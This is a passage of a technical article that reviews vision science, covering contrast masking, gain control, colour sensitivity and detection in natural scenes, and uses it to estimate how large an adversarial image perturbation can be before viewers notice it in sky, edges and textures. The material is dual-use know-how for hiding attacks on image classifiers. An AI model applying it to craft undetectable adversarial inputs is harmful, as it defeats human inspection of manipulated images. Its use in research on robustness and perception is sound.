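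Winkler and Süsstrunk found the same pattern on photographs. Noise limited to 5 to 10 cycles per degree needed less energy to become visible than unfiltered noise, and noise limited to 10 to 20 needed more. So at equal ε, noise made against an adversarially trained network should be easier to see, because more of its energy is in coarse patterns.

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to many images. The simplest kind is a single wave. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* used waves of 10/255 and 20/255, at the frequency that fooled the network most often. Yin and colleagues found waves that cut an ImageNet network's accuracy to below 30%. If their L2 norm of 15.7 applies to each channel of a 224×224-pixel image, these waves have an amplitude of about 25/255.

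Single waves are hard to hide on a plain background because all their energy is at one fineness. When the three colour channels change together on mid-grey, 10 levels give a contrast of about 15%. This is nearly three times the threshold for vertical stripes one pixel wide, and about fifty times the threshold at 2 cycles per degree.

### Why blue changes are hard to see

The eye has three kinds of cone cell, most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Luminance is the weighted sum of the L and M responses alone. A screen's blue light acts mostly on the S cones, so it adds little luminance. The colour conversion that Watson and colleagues used implies a simple approximation for brightness in code values,

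Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

where R, G and B are the red, green and blue code values. Raising green by 8 raises Y by 4.7, and raising red by 8 raises it by 2.4. The same change to blue raises Y by only 0.9. The L-infinity limit treats all three changes as equal.

A blue change also shifts the hue, which people can detect through two other comparisons. One compares the L and M responses and distinguishes red from green. The other compares the S response with the sum of L and M and distinguishes yellow from violet. For both, Wuerger and colleagues found that sensitivity was highest at 0.5 cycles per degree, the coarsest grating in their main experiment, and fell as the gratings became finer. This pattern is called low-pass. Sensitivity to colour does not fall at the coarse end, as sensitivity to brightness does, because lateral inhibition is much weaker for colour.

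The thresholds in the table above also rise steeply for fine coloured patterns. Watson and colleagues changed the colour in these patterns while holding Y constant. In the finest range, the yellow-purple threshold is nearly four times the brightness threshold.

Noise in the blue channel is much harder to see when it is fine than when it forms large blotches. If an attacker changes only this channel, raising or lowering each pixel's blue value by 8 at random, the brightness and colour parts of the noise are both well below threshold in every range of the table. Arranging the same changes in eight-pixel squares raises both parts to roughly twice their thresholds.

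### Why coloured speckle can still be seen

Many attacks choose the direction of change separately for red, green and blue, which produces coloured speckle. Poor colour vision for fine detail might seem to hide it, but the speckle varies in brightness too. If the three channels move up or down by 8 independently, the standard deviation of Y is

8 × √(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) = 5.3

compared with 8 for grey noise. The speckle thus keeps two-thirds of the brightness variation. In the range from 2.3 to 4.6 cycles per degree, its brightness part is about 1.2 times the threshold, while its red-green part is at about half of its own threshold and its yellow-purple part at about a quarter. People should therefore detect it mainly as a grain of light and dark.

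How fine a coloured pattern people can see is less settled. *Resolution Limit of the Eye* reports a limit of 89 pixels per degree for red-green patterns, almost as high as for black and white, and 53 for yellow-violet. Ashraf and colleagues cite an older red-green estimate, from Kathy Mullen's work in 1985, of only about 12 cycles per degree, or 24 pixels per degree.

The two figures describe different things. Mullen adjusted the colours for each observer to try to remove all variation in brightness, because people differ in which red and green they see as equally bright. The newer study used the same colours for everyone, so some observers could probably see the finest patterns from small remaining differences in brightness. An attacker has the same problem, because noise that keeps Y constant may still vary in brightness for the person looking at it.

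## Why does texture hide noise?

Stripes are the simplest texture to make in a laboratory. Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, measured how much contrast one set of vertical stripes (the target) needed to be visible when laid over another (the mask). The target had 2 cycles per degree, and the mask had between 1 and 4. On each trial, the observer saw two 200-millisecond exposures, both containing the mask, and had to say which one also contained the target. Three practised observers did this at eleven mask contrasts, from 0.05% to 51.2%. The threshold was the target contrast at which observers answered correctly 79% of the time.

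### A faint mask helps and a strong one hides

On a plain screen, the threshold was about 0.3%. The very faintest masks made little difference. As the mask grew stronger, the threshold first went down. On a mask of 0.4% contrast with the same fineness as the target, observers could detect a target two and a half times fainter than on the plain screen. Above a mask contrast of about 0.8%, the effect reversed and the mask began to hide the target. From 3.2% onwards, the threshold followed a power law,

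threshold ∝ (mask contrast)^0.62

The exponent is an average across masks of seven different finenesses, for which it ranged from 0.53 to 0.71. Doubling the mask's contrast therefore raises the threshold by about half, and increasing it tenfold raises the threshold fourfold. With the strongest mask of the same fineness as the target, the threshold was about 4.5%, fifteen times its value on the plain screen.

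If Weber's law held for contrast as it does for luminance, the exponent would be 1. Some laboratories have found this value, but *A power law for contrast discrimination* (Legge, 1981) lists results from several others with exponents between about 0.47 and 0.70.

Photographs mask noise much as stripes mask other stripes. Winkler and Süsstrunk found that they could predict a photograph's noise threshold from the standard deviation of the smoothest small square in the area containing the noise, using squares at least 9 pixels (0.3 degrees) wide. The overall energy of the image did not predict it. The threshold rose with the 0.74th power of this standard deviation for unfiltered noise in a small patch, and with the 0.67th power when the patch was twice as wide. They saw no dip in the threshold, but they suspected that none of their pictures was smooth enough to show one. People may therefore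 see noise more easily on a sky with very faint structure than on a perfectly flat one.

### Dividing by the neighbours

The usual explanation of masking is contrast gain control, also known as divisive normalisation. Cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a particular fineness and orientation at a particular place, and activity in the surrounding cells turns their responses down. Watson and Solomon (1997), in *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, express this as

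r = t^p / (b^q + Σ wⱼ tⱼ^q)

The model first filters the image by the contrast sensitivity function, then passes it through a bank of filters that represent the cells. In the formula, t is the output of one filter, which is large where the image contains the stripes that the filter is tuned to. Raising t to the power p, about 2.3, boosts strong outputs relative to weak ones. The sum in the denominator pools the neighbours. It raises the output tⱼ of every nearby filter, including the filter itself, to the power q, which is 2, and weights it by wⱼ according to how close that filter is in position and orientation. The constant b sets the contrast at which the division begins to matter and keeps the denominator above zero on a blank screen. The result, r, is the response available to the rest of the visual system.

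To predict a threshold, the model calculates r for every filter on two images, one with the target and one without, and combines the differences into one number. People should only just be able to tell the images apart when that number reaches 1.

Legge and Foley had used a simpler version in which the only neighbour in the pool is the filter itself. For stripes that match the filter, their constants give

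r = 45 c^2.4 / (c² + 0.0075²)

where c is the contrast as a fraction. They assumed that each response also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 1. An observer who compares two exposures then gives 79% correct answers when the responses differ by about 1.14. The table applies the formula to a target that adds 1% of contrast to masks of different strengths.

| Contrast of the mask | Response to the mask | Response to mask and target | Change |
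|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 13.3 | 14.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 23.6 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 34.1 | 34.4 | 0.3 |

On the plain screen, the target changes the response by four times the amount needed for detection. On the 5% mask it is almost exactly at threshold, and on the 20% mask it produces less than half the change needed. The target is the same in every row, but a stronger mask makes the denominator larger.

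The formula also produces the dip. On a plain screen, a target of 0.2% contrast changes the response by 0.25, which is far too little to detect. On a mask of 0.5% contrast, the same target changes the response by 1.2, because the mask has already raised the filter's input above the range where it barely responds.

The power law also follows. When the mask is strong, the constant 0.0075² is negligible and r grows as c^2.4 / c², or c^0.4. The slope of that curve is proportional to c^−0.6, so the increase in contrast needed for a fixed change in r grows as c^0.6, close to the exponent of 0.62 that Legge and Foley measured.

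These figures suggest that regular stripes can't hide much. At mid-grey on the reference display, a wave with an amplitude of one level has a contrast of about 1.5%. The model's threshold on a 20% mask is about 2.5%, or 1.7 levels. Even if the power law continued to stripes of full contrast, the threshold for a wave of 2 cycles per degree would be only about 5 levels. An attack that adds a single coarse wave of 8 levels should therefore be visible on any striped background.

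Random pixel noise is much easier to hide. On plain mid-grey, noise of ±8 levels is at most 1.8 times its brightness threshold at any fineness. A striped mask of only 3% contrast raises the threshold for similar stripes two- to threefold. If the same holds at other finenesses, even a weak texture should hide most of this noise, as long as the texture has some contrast at every fineness the noise contains.

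### Which masks hide which patterns

A mask mostly hides patterns that resemble it. In Legge and Foley's experiment, a mask of 4 cycles per degree needed three times as much contrast as one of 2 cycles per degree to hide the target equally well, and a mask of 1 cycle per degree needed six times as much. A strong mask had half its greatest effect when it was about twice or about 0.6 times as fine as the target. The dip required a much closer match. With wide gratings, it had largely disappeared once the fineness of the mask and target differed by a factor of 1.4.

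Masking depends less on orientation. Watson and Solomon fitted their model to measurements by John Foley and Geoffrey Boynton, in which a small patch of vertical stripes lay on stripes tilted by 0 to 90 degrees. The mask's effect weakened as it tilted away from the target but did not vanish. The fitted model reproduced this with a denominator that pooled nearly all orientations and a numerator that responded to one. Stripes that cross the target therefore add to the denominator but not the numerator, so they hide the target and produce no dip.

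The fit was good, with a typical error of 1.7 decibels for one observer and 2.0 for the other, slightly less than the 2.1 decibels by which the observers differed from each other. But the patterns appeared for only 33 milliseconds, and Foley later found that masking spread less across orientations at 100 milliseconds. People look at photographs for much longer than that, so noise may be easier to see on wood grain or corduroy, where most of the contrast runs in one direction, than on gravel, where it runs in all directions.

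The pool also seems to be small. Watson and Solomon put its width at roughly half a degree, or 18 pixels on the reference display, for stripes of 2 cycles per degree. Their data did not constrain this figure much, and estimates based on how strong a pattern looks, rather than on whether it can be detected, are more than ten times larger. If the smaller figure is right, rocks can hide noise on themselves and along a narrow border, but not in the sky above them.

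### Detection on natural scenes

Watson and Solomon left random backgrounds out of their model, but real textures are partly random. Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017) dealt with such backgrounds directly in *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, the study that UT Austin News reported. They cut 1,204 calibrated photographs into millions of patches 0.8 degrees wide, then sorted the patches into 1,000 bins by luminance, RMS contrast and similarity to the target.

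Sebastian and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the patch's spectrum and the target's, with both spectra broken down by fineness and orientation. The cosine is 1 if the spectra have the same shape and 0 if they have nothing in common. It doesn't depend on phase, that is, on where the light and dark stripes fall.

Three observers looked for a small grating or plaid of 4 cycles per degree. On each trial they saw one patch of a photograph, with its original surroundings, for a quarter of a second and said whether the target was there. They knew exactly what to look for and where, but no background appeared twice and they had no clean copy for comparison. The threshold was the amplitude that gave a d′ of 1, or 69% correct answers.

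As with luminance, the thresholds rose nearly linearly with contrast and with similarity. The rise with contrast is steeper than the power law for stripes. Once the contrast is more than a few percent, doubling it roughly doubles the threshold, whereas doubling the contrast of stripes would raise the threshold by half. A mask of pure random noise has the same effect. In a demonstration by Allard, Faubert and Pelli in *Using Noise to Characterize Vision*, the threshold stays constant while the noise is too weak to see, then rises in proportion to the noise's contrast.

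### When the background looks like the target

Sebastian and colleagues explain the straight lines with an idealised observer that searches with a template. It multiplies the patch by a copy of the target, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. A target of amplitude a raises the total by a. But a patch of bark or grass also produces a total of its own, because it may happen to be light and dark in the same places as the target. This total varies from patch to patch with a standard deviation of σ, so a high total can come from a target or from an unlucky background. The observer's sensitivity is

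d′ = a / σ

and its threshold, at a d′ of 1, is simply σ. The background's variability thus acts as noise in the decision, even if the eye registers every pixel perfectly.

They calculated σ for both targets in all 1,000 bins. A single formula accounts for 99.6% of the variation among the 2,000 values:

σ = 1.38 × L × (C − 0.015) × (S − 0.071)

where L is the luminance as a fraction of the brightest point in the photograph, C is the RMS contrast and S is the similarity. Because the three factors multiply, their effects compound. Raising the contrast from 0.06 to 0.29, the lowest and highest values at which they tested people, makes σ six times as large. Raising the similarity from 0.16 to 0.38 makes it three and a half times as large. A patch that is high in both has a σ about twenty times that of a patch that is low in both.

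The formula describes photographs, but human thresholds followed the same pattern as the template observer's, with a correlation of 0.98 across all conditions, although they were about 2.8 times as high. This strongly supports the account. However, the experiments varied luminance, contrast and similarity one at a time, so the only evidence that their effects also multiply in people came from pilot data.

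In a further experiment, the contrast and similarity of the background changed at random from trial to trial, and so did the amplitude of the target. The template observer does badly here because it uses one cut-off for saying "yes", and a cut-off that suits a smooth patch produces constant false alarms on a rough one. People's accuracy hardly changed. This would happen if they first divided the template's total by the σ expected from the luminance, contrast and similarity of the surroundings, so that one cut-off suited every patch. This division is gain control again, derived here from the statistics of photographs instead of the behaviour of cells.

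It also suggests why people miss targets on backgrounds that never change. With Legge and Foley's stripes, σ is zero, so the template observer would make no mistakes. Sebastian and colleagues argue that evolution built the division into early vision because natural backgrounds are always changing, and that it operates automatically even when the background is fixed. The division then shrinks the response to the target relative to noise that arises later in the brain. This argument fits the data, although its claim about evolution can't be tested directly. The template account also can't explain the limit on detection against a flat sky, where σ is again zero and the limit must come from noise in the visual system itself.

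Viewers can't have a template for adversarial noise because its exact pattern is new in every image, so they can only look for unexpected grain. The same reasoning should still apply, with the natural variation in grain taking the place of σ. Patches of clear sky are all about equally smooth, so a little extra grain stands out, but one patch of gravel can easily be grainier than the next without any added noise.

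### Does similarity hide a pattern or reveal it?

Five years later, another experiment seemed to contradict the finding on similarity. Rideaux, West and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, added small edge-like patterns to photographs of objects. In half of the trials they copied the patterns from the photograph itself, so that each one lay along an existing edge, and in the other half they took them from a different photograph. The patterns that followed the edges were more similar to their background and should have been harder to see, but all three observers found them easier to see.

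A second experiment showed why. The researchers kept the patterns along the edges but swapped light and dark. Similarity barely changed, at 0.71 compared with 0.70, because it doesn't depend on phase. Accuracy fell to 49%, about what guessing between two pictures would give. A pattern that is light on the light side of an edge strengthens the edge. Reversing the pattern weakens the edge instead, and a slightly weakened edge doesn't look like an addition to anyone who hasn't seen the original.

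The tasks differed in ways that could matter. Sebastian and colleagues' observers judged one patch and knew where the target would be. Rideaux and colleagues' observers searched two different photographs, each two degrees wide, for patterns that could be anywhere in them, and their thresholds were about ten times higher. These photographs showed objects instead of outdoor scenes, and the patterns sat on the points of highest contrast. Every observer was also one of the paper's authors. They did the first experiment at home on laptops during a lockdown, but a second experiment in a laboratory repeated its main result.

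Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, largely settled the matter by measuring both kinds of similarity in the 2017 task and showing that both groups had found a real effect. Thresholds were higher when the background had the same mixture of fineness and orientation as the target. At any given level of that similarity, thresholds were lower when the background's light and dark areas also lined up with the target's, by a factor of about two between the extremes.

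A template observer should do best when the background neither matches nor opposes the target, because its total then varies least, so it would not show the second effect. Zhang and colleagues found that a small uncertainty about position removes most of the discrepancy. Two of their observers could only just tell when a target was 2 minutes of arc off centre, which is about one pixel on the reference display. An observer with this much uncertainty must consider several positions and use the strongest response. A target that opposes the background lowers the response at its own position, so the observer uses a stronger response from nearby instead. The model with this uncertainty predicts the right direction but too large an effect, 16 decibels instead of 6 or 7.

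If the light and dark pixels of adversarial noise mostly don't line up in any consistent way with those of the photograph, the 2017 kind of similarity is what matters, and noise is best hidden in a texture with the same mix of fine and coarse detail and the same orientations. The phase effect also suggests that an attacker's changes should be harder to notice when they soften existing detail than when they sharpen it by the same amount.

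### Unfamiliar patterns hide more

Gain control and random variation don't account for all of the masking. In *Image quality and entropy masking*, Watson, Borthwick and Taylor (1997) chose several masks with the same contrast energy, so that gain control should affect the target about equally on each. The target was a small patch of stripes at 4 cycles per degree. A regular grating raised its threshold by an average of 2.7 decibels, a factor of 1.4, while random noise about as fine as the target raised it by 13.5 decibels, a factor of 4.7. With the grating, the threshold fell for one observer and rose by about 6 decibels for the other two, which is still only a factor of two.

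Random variation could explain this if the noise differed between the two exposures that observers compared. So in one condition, each trial used a new sample of noise but showed the same sample twice, once with the target and once without. Subtracting one exposure from the other would have left only the target, but the threshold was as high as before, so the observers could not subtract the background. Texture can therefore still hide adversarial noise from someone who sees the clean image too, at least when the two images appear one after the other.

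Practice did help. When every trial used the same sample of noise, thresholds fell gradually over many blocks of trials, almost to the level found with the grating. A photograph at first masked the target about as much as random noise did, but observers learned it much faster, and most of its masking disappeared. Observers showed no sign of learning white noise, which contains detail at every scale, within seven blocks.

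Watson and colleagues proposed the name entropy masking for this effect, after the measure of how much information a signal contains. A mask hides more when the observer knows less about it. They did not offer a mechanism, but they noticed that the simpler patterns took less time to learn. By their count, describing the masks in terms of waves takes 2 numbers for the grating, about 99 for the photograph, 476 for the filtered noise and 16,384 for the white noise.

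Entropy masking explains why gravel hides more noise than a brick wall or a striped shirt of equal contrast. A viewer who has seen a few bricks can predict what the next one looks like, but can't do the same with stones in gravel. Wu and four co-authors argued similarly in 2013 that masking formulas based on contrast alone overestimate how much edges can hide and underestimate how much textures can. Familiarity with an image should also weaken the masking, so researchers who have stared at the same few test images for months may see noise that first-time viewers would miss.

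### A mask flattens the contrast sensitivity function

On a plain background, the threshold for fine stripes of 16 cycles per degree is about nine times the threshold at 4 cycles per degree. A mask makes this difference smaller. Watson and Solomon's model explains this by applying the contrast sensitivity function to both the target and the mask before it calculates masking. At frequencies where the eye is more sensitive, it also responds more strongly to the mask, so the mask hides more.

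The gain-control formula gives a rough size for the effect. Let S now stand for the sensitivity on a plain background and m for the contrast of the mask. After filtering, the mask has a strength of S × m, and a target needs a filtered strength proportional to (S × m)^0.6. Dividing by S turns this back into contrast on the screen:

threshold ∝ m^0.6 / S^0.4

S is nine times lower for the fine stripes, but their masked threshold is only 9^0.4, or 2.4, times higher than that of the coarse stripes when the mask is equally strong at both stripe widths. If a photograph has more of its contrast in coarse patterns, the two thresholds are even closer.

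Measurements agree on the direction of the effect. Rideaux and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Peter Bex and others, in which watching films reduced people's sensitivity most for coarse patterns. *CSF flattening due to the masking signal*, a data set made for HDR-VDP, tests the effect in a still picture. HDR-VDP is a program that predicts visible differences between images. The data set contains thresholds for patches of stripes, from 4 to 16 cycles per degree, on three parts of a portrait that differ in how strongly they mask. The three parts also differed greatly in luminance, so brightness contributes to any comparison between them.

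Winkler and Süsstrunk's results with noise on photographs also fit. The threshold rose with the 0.69th power of the activity in the photograph for noise of 5 to 10 cycles per degree, but only with the 0.46th power for noise of 10 to 20 cycles per degree. A texture ten times as active as another can therefore hide about five times as much of the coarser noise, but only about three times as much of the finer noise.

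Texture changes which part of the noise reveals an attack. It best hides the faint clumps that people notice on a flat sky. It does less to hide the pixel-fine grain, so once the clumps have disappeared, the grain limits how far an attacker can raise ε.

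## How much noise can sky, an edge and a texture each hide?

Gratings and random noise help to explain masking, but photographs also contain outlines, faces and plain walls. Chandler and colleagues measured how well 14 pieces of real photographs, each 64 pixels (1.7 degrees) wide, hide distortion. They sorted the pieces by eye into edges, textures and structures. An edge was a boundary between even areas, as on a post or a leaf. The textures were fur, wood, newspaper and basketwork. Structures, such as a hand, a cat or a flower, were more complex than an edge but more organised than a texture.

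To compare the three kinds fairly, they raised or lowered the contrast of each patch around its average code value. They tested all 14 patches at RMS contrasts from 0.08 to 0.64, and also tested two patches of each kind at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. A patch with a contrast of 0.01 is almost flat, because its code values vary by less than one level at mid-grey on the reference display.

The target was the kind of error that image compression leaves. A wavelet transform splits an image into bands, each containing detail of a particular orientation and range of sizes, and a compression program rounds the values in each band to save space. Chandler and colleagues rounded the values in only one band, which added faint vertical ripples centred on 4.6 cycles per degree. Four people, including one of the authors, each completed the experiment twice. The table gives the average RMS contrast at which they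 detected the ripples.

| Contrast of the patch | Edges | Structures | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.64 | 0.029 | 0.075 | 0.123 |

Thresholds were similar on edges, structures and textures up to a patch contrast of 0.04, then diverged. From the lowest contrast to the highest, the threshold rose about threefold on edges, ninefold on structures and fifteenfold on textures. Averaged over the two highest contrasts, thresholds were 4.3 times as high on textures as on edges, and 2.6 times as high on structures as on edges.

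The study used only four or five patches of each kind, and patches of the same kind differed a good deal. At full contrast, the standard error of the texture threshold is 0.038, nearly a third of the threshold itself, and its range overlaps with that of the structures. The gap between textures and edges is much more reliable. It also fits the broader pattern that thresholds generally rose with complexity when the researchers ranked all 14 patches by eye, from the simplest edge to the most complex texture.

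### Why the standard model overrates edges

Chandler and colleagues compared these thresholds with the predictions of the standard gain-control model, which divides each filter's response by the activity of its neighbours. With parameters close to the usual ones, the model predicted the thresholds on textures well. With the same parameters, it predicted far too high thresholds on high-contrast edges, where its typical error was more than twice that of a model fitted to edges.

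In a distorted photograph of a horse, for example, the distortion is easiest to see in the flat sky around the horse's ears. The model failed to detect it there because it overestimated how much the outline of the ears would hide.

The model makes this mistake because its denominator sums contrast regardless of its arrangement. A sharp outline can add as much to the sum as a patch of fur, so the model reduces the response to the distortion by a similar amount in both places.

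The fitted parameters show how large the difference is. Chandler and colleagues kept the exponent p in the numerator at 2.4 and let the exponent q in the denominator vary. The best value of q was 2.32 for textures, 1.94 for structures and 1.72 for edges. When the mask is strong, the model's threshold grows roughly as

threshold ∝ (mask contrast)^(1 − p + q)

which gives exponents of 0.92, 0.54 and 0.32. Doubling the contrast of a texture therefore raises the threshold by about 90%, but doubling the contrast of an edge raises it by only 25%. The value for textures is close to the nearly proportional rise that Sebastian and colleagues found on patches of natural scenes.

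Using separate parameters for edges and textures describes the difference between them without explaining it, and the parameters don't describe edges very well. The correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was 0.94 for textures but only 0.58 for edges, even with parameters fitted to edges. The refitted model gets the general level of the edge thresholds right but is poor at predicting which edges and contrasts hide more noise.

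One likely explanation is that an edge has flat areas on both sides. A patch that is half black and half white has very high RMS contrast, but neither half contains detail that could hide noise. Observers can look for the noise in these plain areas instead of at the boundary.

Winkler and Süsstrunk found evidence that people look for smooth places when trying to detect noise. Their 13 observers searched for random noise in grey photographs about 13 degrees wide. Doubling the width of the noise patch quadruples its total energy at the same noise strength, and observers needed more total energy to detect noise in the larger patch. Most of the added energy didn't help them because they relied on a small part of the image. This is why the smoothest small square predicted the detection threshold so well, with a correlation of 0.95 for unfiltered noise.

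Sebastian (2016), in *Pattern detection in natural images*, tested the idea more directly by varying the contrast of the background underneath a single target. This substantially affected how easily people detected the target. The results matched an ideal observer that relies more on the parts of the target where the background has little contrast, and a background with an edge between two plain areas leaves many such parts.

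Entropy masking is another possible explanation, because an edge is predictable along its length. Chandler and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two explanations, because their edges were predictable and also had flat areas on either side.

The general form of the model may still be sound. Reichert and Wichmann, in *A modular image-computable psychophysical spatial vision model*, point to a 2017 version by Heiko Schütt and Felix Wichmann that also filters the image and then divides by neighbouring activity. That version can explain measurements of masking by natural images as well as by gratings. This is a broader test than a handful of isolated edges at very high contrast, and it suggests that the problem may lie in how a particular version sets its parameters and combines its responses rather than in the division.

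Chandler and colleagues also tested whether their three kinds were useful for whole photographs, by building a compression program that classified each 16-by-16-pixel block as texture, structure or edge and rounded its values accordingly. Across 24 photographs, the files were on average 8% smaller than those from a program that treated everything as texture. Ten viewers compared the two programs' results for six of the photographs and chose the new program's version two-thirds of the time.

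The improvement came even though the program sorted blocks rather poorly, agreeing with the labels of three expert viewers on only 56% of them. But it mistook an edge for a texture in just 9 of 1,622 edge blocks. That mistake would do the most harm, because it puts too much distortion on the edge.

### Threshold maps of thirty photographs

Sorting patches by hand works for an experiment with 14 patches, but most parts of a photograph don't fit neatly into one kind. In *Local masking in natural images*, Alam, Vilankar and colleagues (2014) instead measured thresholds across 30 whole photographs. They divided each photograph into patches 1.9 degrees wide and added vertical noise of 3.7 cycles per degree to one patch at a time. The resulting 1,080 thresholds map how much of this noise each patch could hide.

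Alam and colleagues then looked for simple properties that predict the thresholds. Sharpness was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.7, which accounts for about half of the variation. No other simple measure had a correlation above 0.52, so each accounted for at most about a quarter.

Thresholds tend to rise with sharpness, which seems at odds with the low thresholds on edges, since edges can be very sharp. The correlation probably arises because clear skies and blurred backgrounds score low on sharpness, while leaves and stones in focus score high. Isolated outlines between two plain areas may be too rare in ordinary photographs to weaken the correlation much.

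A gain-control model did better than any single property, with an average correlation of 0.79. *Visual masking in natural scenes* reports a correlation of 0.83 for an optimised version, with a typical error of 5.2 decibels, or a factor of 1.8. A further correction for recognisable objects improved the predictions where the model had done poorly, such as for a photograph of geckos, where the correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.77. This somewhat supports the view that people notice distortion more easily on things they recognise.

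In *Near-Threshold Perceptual Distortion Prediction Based on Optimal Structure Classification*, Liu and Allebach used the same thresholds to train a model that sorts image content without human labels. When limited to four groups, the model divided a photograph of birds and a cactus roughly into smooth sky, edges, texture and something in between. These groups are close to the categories Chandler and colleagues had chosen by eye. The final model used ten groups and judged each patch by the 10% of its area where the distortion was most visible.

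The typical error was 4.4 decibels, a factor of 1.7, compared with 6.7 decibels for Watson and Solomon's model when Liu and Allebach tuned it to the same photographs. A standard machine-learning method did almost as well without sorting patches by structure. It combined 14 simple properties of each patch and had an error of 4.6 decibels, although most such properties are weak predictors on their own.

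The errors were smallest on flat patches, at 2.8 decibels, and between 3.5 and 4.0 decibels on textured ones. On very dark patches they reached 10.8 decibels, a factor of 3.5, because patches that looked almost the same had very different thresholds. An attacker can therefore predict fairly well how little noise a bright sky will hide, but deep shadow is much harder to judge.

### From thresholds to ε

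We can use Chandler and colleagues' thresholds to estimate how large ε can be in each kind of region before people see the noise. The estimate is only illustrative because it applies thresholds for one kind of distortion to another.

Suppose an attacker randomly raises or lowers each pixel by 8 levels, changing all three colour channels together. At mid-grey on the reference display, this noise has an RMS contrast of 0.119. Only part of it falls in the band that Chandler and colleagues tested.

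The wavelet transform halves the resolution in both directions at each level, and the tested band belongs to the third level. It therefore has one value for every block of 8 by 8 pixels, or 1/64 as many values as the image has pixels. When the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, its power is spread evenly over all the wavelet values, so this band gets 1/64 of the power. Amplitude is the square root of power, which makes the band's share of the contrast 1/8:

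0.119 / 8 = 0.015

This is nearly twice the threshold of 0.008 on an almost flat patch, but only about half the threshold at a strong edge, a fifth on a strong structure and an eighth on a strong texture. Noise at the usual ε of 8/255 should therefore be visible on the sky and hidden at the edge, in the structure and in the texture.

The same calculation can be turned around. The contrast of the noise grows almost in proportion to ε, so the largest ε that stays unseen is about

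ε = 8 × threshold / 0.015

in code values. "Unseen" here means at or below the detection threshold. The ranges in the table are one standard error either way, and reflect only the differences between patches of the same kind.

| Region | Threshold in the tested band | Largest unseen ε (levels) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat, such as clear sky | 0.008 | 4 | |
| Strong edge | 0.029 | 16 | 9 to 22 |
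| Strong structure | 0.075 | 40 | 28 to 52 |
| Strong texture | 0.123 | 66 | 46 to 87 |

An independent experiment supports the figure for the sky. On the reference display, a contrast of 0.008 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.54 code values. Watson and colleagues' wavelet experiment, which used a plain grey screen, gives a threshold of about 0.55 for a third-level band at this display resolution.

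The figure for texture is harder to check. Raising a texture's contrast from 0.01 to 0.64 makes its smoothest small square 64 times as active. If the power law that Winkler and Süsstrunk found for random noise held over this whole range, the threshold would rise by a factor of 64^0.74, or about 22. The estimated rise is a factor of about 15, which is in reasonable agreement because very faint textures mask noise less than the power law implies. However, Winkler and Süsstrunk had few photographs with strong masking.

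Comparing sky and rocks in the same picture would be a better test. HDR-VDP's *About the data set* describes such an experiment, with separate measurements of white noise on the sky and the rocks of one photograph and on the grass of another.

### How the assumptions change the estimate

The estimate makes these assumptions:

- people detect the noise through one band only;
- the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and the same in all three colour channels;
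- the edges, structures and textures have an extreme contrast of 0.64;
- the viewers are practised, and compare the image with a clean copy side by side.

All four figures are too high because each considers only one band. Random noise also fills the neighbouring bands, and people can combine what they see across them. Chandler and colleagues' version of the model does this by raising the response in each band to the power 1.5, adding the results and raising the sum to the power 1/1.5. If six bands are equally close to threshold, their combined response is 6^(1/1.5), or 3.3, times that of one band.

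This would lower the largest unseen ε from 66 levels to about 20 on a strong texture, where the response grows roughly in proportion to the noise. On a flat patch, the response grows with the 2.4th power of the noise, so ε would fall less, from 4 levels to between 2 and 3. Texture would then hide about eight times as much noise as sky, instead of fifteen times as much.

Adversarial noise is often not independent from pixel to pixel. Noise made against an adversarially trained network is coarser, so the largest ε that stays invisible would be smaller everywhere. Coloured speckle keeps only two-thirds of the brightness variation, so this limit rises by half if people detect the noise by its brightness alone. Texture should also help hide the colour variation. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* reports thresholds for distortion in the two colour signals that many image formats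 store alongside brightness. These thresholds correlated relatively strongly with variance, entropy and edge density.

Most textures have a contrast far below 0.64. Sebastian and colleagues left out patches above 0.32 because thresholds on them are impractical to measure on a standard display. Frazor and Geisler (2006) found that contrast also varies widely within a single photograph, so even a gravel path will have low-contrast areas that hide less noise. With the exponent of 0.92 for textures, and still counting only one band, the largest unseen ε drops from 66 levels at a contrast of 0.64 to about 35 at 0.32 and fewer than 20 at 0.16. In the highest-contrast textures, an attacker may not be able to use the full 66 levels, because many pixels are too close to black or white.

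The viewing conditions push the estimate the other way. Chandler and colleagues showed observers a strong example of the distortion before each series of trials and always placed a clean copy of the patch next to the distorted one. Sebastian and colleagues, as well as Zhang and colleagues, object that people rarely have such a copy in everyday life.

A small test suggests that people can detect fainter noise when they have a clean copy for comparison. Baker, Summers and colleagues (2022), in *A psychophysical performance-based approach to the quality assessment of image processing algorithms*, showed people two photographs in succession, for a tenth of a second each, and asked which one contained white noise. The photographs were normally different, but when one observer saw two copies of the same photograph, thresholds fell by 1.8 decibels, or a factor of 1.2. Taken at face value, this would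 raise the limit on the sky from 4 levels to about 5 for someone without the original. The benefit could well be larger when people have several seconds to compare the images spot by spot.

The figure of 16 levels for edges needs a further correction because it depends on where the distortion lies. Chandler and colleagues rounded wavelet values, which changes little in an even area because the values there are already close to zero, so most of their distortion was probably near the edge. Random noise with a uniform ε covers the flat areas on both sides as densely as the edge. If people judge a patch by its smoothest spot, as Winkler and Süsstrunk found, they will see the noise in those flat areas at about 4 levels, and only a narrow strip along the edge can hide more.

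## How are these effects turned into a limit for each pixel?

Image engineers needed such limits for compression and watermarking, which hides a mark in the pixels, long before anyone attacked a neural network. A just-noticeable-difference (JND) map estimates how far each pixel's code value can change before people notice.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2017) apply their map to compression in *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity*. Their program moves each pixel towards the average of its 8-by-8-pixel block, by no more than the map's limit for that pixel. On 12 photographs, this made JPEG files 14% smaller on average, and viewers slightly preferred the result. This is a fairly forgiving test of a map, because people notice softened detail less than added detail.

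### The pixel-domain recipe

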